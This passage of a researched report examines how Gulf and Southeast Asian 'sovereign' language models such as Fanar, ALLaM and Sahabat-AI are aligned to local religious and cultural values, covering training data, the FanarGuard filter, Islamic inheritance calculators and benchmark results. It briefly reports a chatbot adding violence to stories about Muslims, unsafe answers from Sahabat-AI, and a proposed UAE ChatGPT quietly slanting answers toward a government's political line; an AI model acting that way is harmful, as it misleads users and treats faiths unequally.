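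| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | GoTo and Indosat | The two companies |
| ILMU (Malaysia) | YTL AI Labs | YTL, a private conglomerate |
| NurAI (Malaysia) | Zetrix AI | The company |

SDAIA wrote the Saudi ethics principles and also developed the first ALLaM models, so it could have applied its own rule on cultural values to them. But *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) presents the project mainly as a way to teach a model Arabic without making its English worse. The religious claims came later, from HUMAIN, the company that took over the model. When it launched Humain Chat in August 2025, it advertised "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance" (HUMAIN, 2025). Its evidence was a score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that has little to do with Islam.

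Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first version of Fanar, according to *Fanar* (2025). There is no penalty for ignoring the ministry's guidelines on cultural norms, but the ministry could influence a model's answers more directly by funding the model.

The current Fanar and the version of Sahabat-AI that researchers have tested were both built on Gemma, an open model by Google. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar 2.0*, call the Qatari platform sovereign because their institute trains and runs every part of it. But Google chose the text that Gemma first learned from, and most of it was presumably not Arabic. Any Western assumptions the model picked up from that text were already in it when the Qatari team began training it.

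The scores below cover Fanar, ALLaM and Sahabat-AI, but not Falcon Arabic, ILMU or NurAI. Statements about culture or sharia by the makers of the last three models are not evidence of how those models answer.

### How values enter during training

Developers first choose the text used to train a model. More than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped compile the training data for ALLaM, a Saudi model, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). A model trained on ministries' documents would probably learn the official account of Saudi history and law, even if nobody intended it.

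The Fanar team removed advertising and adult content from its Arabic web data. It also left out verses of the Quran, presumably because a language model can easily misquote them. But user logs showed that Fanar quoted verses anyway. The team then trained the model to put markers around each verse so that another program could check the wording.

Fine-tuning comes next. Fanar's developers trained it on about 4 million sample answers, then on 280,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The second step, direct preference optimisation, makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one and less likely to give answers like the rejected one. To teach cultural norms, the developers sorted user complaints into themes and generated good and bad answers for each theme. They used "uncensored" models, which rarely refuse a request, to write bad answers.

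HUMAIN has published less about this step. It says more than 600 experts and 250 evaluators helped refine ALLaM 34B, the model behind Humain Chat. Its announcement does not identify them or the answers they rejected, so readers cannot tell whether the group included religious scholars.

### What counts as "culturally aligned"?

Fanar also has a filter that checks questions and answers while people use the chatbot. The filter, described in *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for safety and one for cultural alignment. Whoever runs the filter decides which scores are too low.

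An answer can be safe and still fail on culture. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues give these examples:

- A user's parents disapprove of the user's way of life, and the chatbot says it is fine to keep some distance from them.
- A user asks how to make a Caribbean cake, and the recipe includes rum.
- A user asks whether sex before marriage is permissible, and the chatbot calls it a personal choice between consenting people.

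A secular regulator would probably accept all three answers, and a Lebanese Christian might want the rum cake. Fatehkia and colleagues define alignment by norms that people "widely" recognise in Arab societies, and deliberately leave out differences between communities within them. In Qatar, where most residents are foreigners, many users belong to none of these communities.

The researchers started with answers that Fanar's users had flagged as culturally wrong, not with an official list of norms. They grouped these answers into topics such as gender roles, religious sensitivity and politics, then added more topics for broader coverage. Users who complained therefore had more influence than those who were satisfied or who stopped using the chatbot without saying why.

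Other AI models, made by Alibaba in China, Google in the United States and Cohere in Canada, then scored the training examples using written instructions. As a result, a filter for Arab norms was trained on foreign models' ratings. The researchers averaged the scores for safety but took the lowest score for culture, so one model's low score was enough to mark an answer down.

Three reviewers who spoke Arabic and English rated 1,448 answers to 1,008 sensitive questions. About 20 percent of the answers from Fanar and ALLaM scored below 3, compared with 30–37 percent for three general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fanar had already answered many of the questions badly, which if anything made the test harder for it. This is the best evidence that training on local values changes a model's answers.

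The difference is moderate, though, and the reviewers often disagreed. On average, each reviewer's score was 0.8 points away from the mean of the other two. The filter did about as well, with an average error of 0.79. That is a large error on a five-point scale, so an answer the reviewers found acceptable could easily fail the filter.

### How Fanar answers a question about Islam

Fanar sends religious questions to a separate system, which Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, describe in detail. Suppose a user asks whether Islam permits music. The system works roughly like this:

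1. A small classifier decides whether the question is about Islam. It was right for 94.4 percent of 1,716 test questions.
2. A language model sorts the question into one of nine types, such as a legal ruling, a Quran verse or prayer times. The sorting was right for 90.1 percent of 705 real questions.
3. For a legal ruling, the system searches a collection of religious texts and normally retrieves 12 documents.
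4. The language model writes an answer from them. Its instructions rank the Quran first, then authenticated sayings of the Prophet, then scholarly consensus, then reasoning by analogy. It should separate the ruling from the evidence and admit uncertainty when sources conflict.
5. If the answer quotes the Quran, the model can fetch the exact verse from a database.
6. A program links each citation to its source so that the user can check it.

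The third step, retrieval, probably matters most for values. The collection includes classical legal works and modern fatwas, but the paper does not name the scholars who wrote the fatwas. The paper also gives two sizes for the collection, over 50,000 and over 500,000 documents, perhaps because legal questions use only part of the collection.

If a Muslim woman asked Fanar whether she could marry a Christian, the model would probably report the majority ruling against it. It would only mention the modern scholars who disagree if their work was in the collection it searches and the search found it. A developer could therefore hide a minority view by leaving a few books out of the collection, without writing any rule against that view.

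#### Rules written as code

Fanar uses ordinary programs to calculate inheritance and zakat, the annual payment to charity that Islam requires, because language models make arithmetic mistakes. The inheritance calculator first gives each heir the fixed share set out in the Quran, then distributes any remainder to other relatives in a set order.

Sometimes the fixed shares add up to more than the estate. If a woman leaves a husband, two daughters and both parents, the shares are:

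Husband 1/4 + daughters 2/3 + mother 1/6 + father 1/6 = 15/12

The calculator reduces every share in proportion. The husband gets 3/15, the daughters 8/15 between them, and each parent 2/15. From an estate of 150,000 riyals, the husband would receive 30,000 instead of 37,500.

In other cases, money is left over. If a man leaves only a wife and one daughter, their shares are 1/8 and 1/2, which leaves 3/8. Jurists disagree on whether a wife can have part of this surplus. If she can't, she keeps 1/8 and the daughter gets 7/8. If she can, the wife gets 1/5 of the estate and the daughter 4/5. When the Sunni schools of law differ like this, the calculator shows the results side by side.

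But it covers only Sunni law. Shia jurists reject the proportional reduction in the first example, so a Shia family could get the wrong amounts from a calculator that works as its developers intended. They also reject analogy, the fourth item in the model's instructions, as a source of law.

The zakat calculator also reflects a choice about values. Zakat is due only above a minimum level of wealth, which jurists define as the value of either 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. Fanar uses the lower of the two, following scholars who think this helps the poor by making more people pay. If gold cost $100 a gram and silver $1, the thresholds would be $8,500 and $595. Someone with $2,000 would owe 2.5 percent, or $50, under Fanar's rule and nothing under the gold threshold.

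#### Who checks the answers?

Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues do not describe any step in which a religious scholar approves an answer before the user sees it. They say the system cannot replace scholars or issue binding fatwas, and that users should consult a scholar on serious personal matters. Users had accessed the system about 1.9 million times in less than a year, so checking every answer by hand would be impractical. Users liked 77.4 percent of the 6,441 answers they rated, but they may not know when a ruling is wrong.

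The team tested the inheritance calculator against fatwas from IslamWeb, a site run by Qatar's religious affairs ministry. The team used GPT-5 to compare the results, and 802 of 883 cases (90.8 percent) matched. In a second run with a different setup, 84.5 percent matched. In this test, official interpretation did enter the model's development, because the ministry's site supplied the answers treated as correct.

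### Do general models know less about Islam?

Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues also compared their system with other models on five tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Fanar alone" is the language model without the religious tools.

| Test | Questions | Fanar with tools | Fanar alone | ALLaM 7B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers (IslamicFaithQA) | 3,810 | 65.4 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
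| Islamic law and finance (FatwaQA) | 2,000 | 65.1 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Inheritance (QIAS) | 1,000 | 72.2 | 63.5 | 52.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Islamic culture (PalmX) | 1,000 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| Ethical principles (IslamTrust) | 406 | 94.2 | 83.2 | 57.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 76.5 | 62.4 | 45.9 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

In the first two tests, another AI model compared each answer with a reference answer. The other three were multiple choice, with one option marked correct.

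Fanar's tools raised its average by 14 points, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still did slightly better overall and also scored higher on the test of Islamic ethical principles. That test is multiple-choice, so it measures whether a model can recognise the expected answer, not whether it holds Islamic values.

The tools helped most on the two tests with written answers, where a model without sources often invents something. They added about 21 points on Islamic law and finance and 17 on short factual questions. The weak result on inheritance is surprising for a system with its own calculator. The developers think the system may have worked out the right shares and then chosen the wrong option. That is plausible, since the calculator did well on the fatwas, but GPT-5's 21-point lead on inheritance still needs explaining.

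The comparison is rough in other ways. The general models could not search the web or use religious sources, though they often can in practice. ALLaM 7B is also much smaller than the model in Humain Chat. The Fanar team's other paper gives a version of ALLaM 7B a score of 84.6 on the Islamic part of PalmX, compared with 45.5 in the table, so how researchers set up a test can apparently matter more than which model they choose.

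#### Knowledge and norms are different

In the PalmX results in Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, the UAE model Jais 2, by the Abu Dhabi company Inception, had the best score on Islamic knowledge, at 89.0 percent. Fanar scored 85.4 percent and Google's own version of Gemma scored 83.4 percent.

The models ranked very differently on the Fanar team's in-house test of cultural alignment. Fanar scored 4.32 and ALLaM 7B 4.10, while Jais 2 scored 3.30, about the same as Gemma (3.34) and Meta's Llama (3.27). A model can therefore answer questions about Islam well and still give advice that the team considers un-Arab.

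The team that wrote this test also trained Fanar to meet the team's own idea of alignment, so Fanar had an advantage. ALLaM did not have this advantage but still scored well, which suggests that its Saudi developers had similar norms in mind.

In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) tested Humain Chat by running 23 prompts five times each and having three AI models judge the 115 answers. Nacar concludes that the model is "culturally grounded". But the prompts mainly covered dialects, facts, arithmetic, creative writing and safety, and writing good Gulf Arabic doesn't show that a chatbot can answer questions about inheritance law.

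### Does Sahabat-AI share Indonesian values?

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on dilemmas from Indonesian news. The researchers started with 279,362 headlines that the newspaper Kompas published in 2024, removed near-duplicates, and used GPT-4o to find stories with a conflict of values. GPT-4o also wrote a question and four possible decisions for each story. After two Indonesian doctoral students checked the questions, 1,834 remained, each linked to one of Pancasila's five principles.

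The researchers recruited 185 Indonesians, and five of them answered each question. A model's score for an answer was the share of those five who chose it, as there was no official right answer. If three chose option A and two chose option B, a model would score 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for the other two options. People disagreed so much that a model that always chose the most popular option would average 0.616.

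The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.515. Sahabat-AI averaged 0.490, and Gemma 2, the Google model it is based on, averaged 0.484. The next table uses a simpler measure, the percentage of questions on which a model chose the most popular answer.

| Model | Plain question | Told to answer as an Indonesian guided by Pancasila |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Sahabat-AI 9B | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.5 | 66.1 |
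| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 71.3 |

Sahabat-AI leads Gemma 2 by about 20 of the 1,834 plain questions, which could be chance. Supryadi and colleagues found similar small gains in other models with extra Southeast Asian training, so the effect may be real. But using a newer and larger model from abroad helps more.

Mentioning Pancasila made most models slightly worse at predicting what Indonesians chose. The researchers suspect that the models don't understand Pancasila well, but it's also possible that ordinary Indonesians don't decide as an ideal Pancasila citizen would. Gemini is an exception, but its low score on the questions that didn't mention Pancasila may be due to a technical problem. Models had to reply with a single letter, and one small model scored under 2 percent on those questions, far worse than guessing, probably because it didn't reply with just a letter.

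According to the researchers, models did worst on religion and national unity. The unity result is partly because people disagreed more on those questions, so no model could score as high. That doesn't explain the result for religion, where people agreed about as much as on the other principles. But only 92 questions covered religion, so a few odd ones could change the score.

When the models wrote their own answers, most of them proposed cooperation in over 75 percent of cases. People more often chose to enforce a rule, give way or avoid the conflict, and Sahabat-AI was closer to them than the other models were. However, people had to pick from four options, which usually represented different approaches, while the models could write anything. Some participants might also have suggested a friendly meeting if they could have written their own answers.

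Local training does not make a model safe either. *IndoSafety* (2025) includes examples of unsafe answers from Sahabat-AI. The paper introduces a test of 2,500 prompts in standard and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and 2,014 training examples to reduce harmful and culturally inappropriate answers. Supryadi and colleagues note that the test also covers attempts to justify harm by misreading Pancasila. For example, someone might cite national unity as a reason to attack a minority.

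### Bias between schools and between faiths

Several tests examine whether models treat the schools of Islamic law equally. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) covers the four main Sunni schools and checks whether a model declines to answer when it can't answer reliably. Gemini, GPT-4o and Fanar did fairly well, but their results varied by language and school, so a follower of a less well-covered school could get worse answers from the same chatbot.

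*IslamicMMLU* (2026) has 10,013 multiple-choice questions and includes a task that shows which school a model leans towards when several rulings are valid. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) goes beyond the Sunni schools and draws on 38 legal texts spanning 1,200 years. *IslamicLegalBench* found large gaps between closed and open models. Adding examples to the prompt did not solve the problem, so a ministry may not be able to fix an open model with a few sample answers.

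None of these tests compares how a model treats a Muslim with how it treats a Hindu or an atheist. In 2021, researchers at Stanford found religious bias in GPT-3, a general model. It added violence to 66 of 100 stories that began with two Muslims walking into a place, far more than when the characters were Christians. Today's models are very different, so the result is weak evidence of how they behave, but it helps explain why Muslim countries want their own models.

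Local models could have the opposite bias. Researchers could test this by giving Fanar or NurAI the same request from users of several faiths, such as for help planning a wedding or complaining about a neighbour's noisy worship, and comparing the answers. The 92 religious dilemmas from Indonesia can't test for this bias, because they measure agreement with a small group of participants, most of whom were probably Muslim.

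### Three ways to serve users who disagree

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can deal with conflicting values.

A chatbot can present the range of reasonable views. Asked about music, it would explain why some Muslim jurists forbid most of it and others allow it. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Fanar's inheritance calculator uses this approach, but only within Sunni law.

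A model can **adapt to the user's values**. Someone who says she follows the Hanafi school would get the Hanafi ruling, and an atheist would get advice without religion. This respects individuals, but it could reinforce prejudice, and in a country that punishes unbelief, atheists would have to put themselves at risk by revealing theirs. The Pancasila prompt applies this approach to a whole country, and it mostly failed to bring models closer to Indonesians.

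A model can also **match the spread of views in the population**. If 60 percent of Indonesians would report a neighbour for some offence, the model would choose reporting 60 percent of the time. This makes sense for simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to give advice, since two people with the same problem could get different answers by chance.

Supryadi and colleagues' test does not really measure this third approach, although they say it compares models with the full spread of human answers. Each model gives one fixed answer per question, and it can get the highest possible score by always siding with the majority and never expressing a minority view.

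FanarGuard doesn't fit any of the three. It compares every answer with one set of Arab norms, and only the operator can adjust how strict it is. Fanar can show several Sunni jurists' views on how to divide an estate, but FanarGuard may reject an answer that departs from social norms, such as one that treats premarital sex as a matter of choice.

This could be a sensible choice for a Qatari service, because it respects the authority that many users recognise. It works less well for users who want to know what people outside that tradition think. Labelling the answer as an Islamic view and offering others on request would help both groups.

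### Country versions of foreign chatbots

Governments may not need to build a model if a foreign company will adapt one for them. On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). According to the article, the chatbot would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

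That last claim comes from a single unnamed source, and the details were unsettled at the time. But G42 is close to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser.

OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model for the UAE, much as the Fanar team did with Gemma, because training a new one would cost too much. But OpenAI would keep control of the model, so the UAE would have to negotiate over values that Qatar's researchers could choose themselves.

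The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with limits where local law requires them. If a user asked for a joke about the Prophet, ChatGPT might refuse and explain that Emirati law prohibits such jokes. In Albergotti's example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a question about gay rights might produce a similar message.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own rules for local versions. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company must say in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was also testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

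A chatbot that favoured the monarchy's political line would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on balance. But OpenAI commits to that rule for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, and a version for government staff might not count as one. Its rules for all deployments are narrower and forbid, among other things, using its models for mass surveillance, persecution or manipulation. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, which contains these rules, in October 2026, so the exact commitments may have changed.

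A notice about missing content is better for users than a silent change, because they know to look elsewhere. Notices work well for a refused joke or a banned topic. They are much harder to use when the model follows a political line by describing a government decision a little more favorably than it otherwise would, without leaving anything out. Researchers could detect this slant by asking the local and global versions the same questions, if the government let outsiders use the local one.
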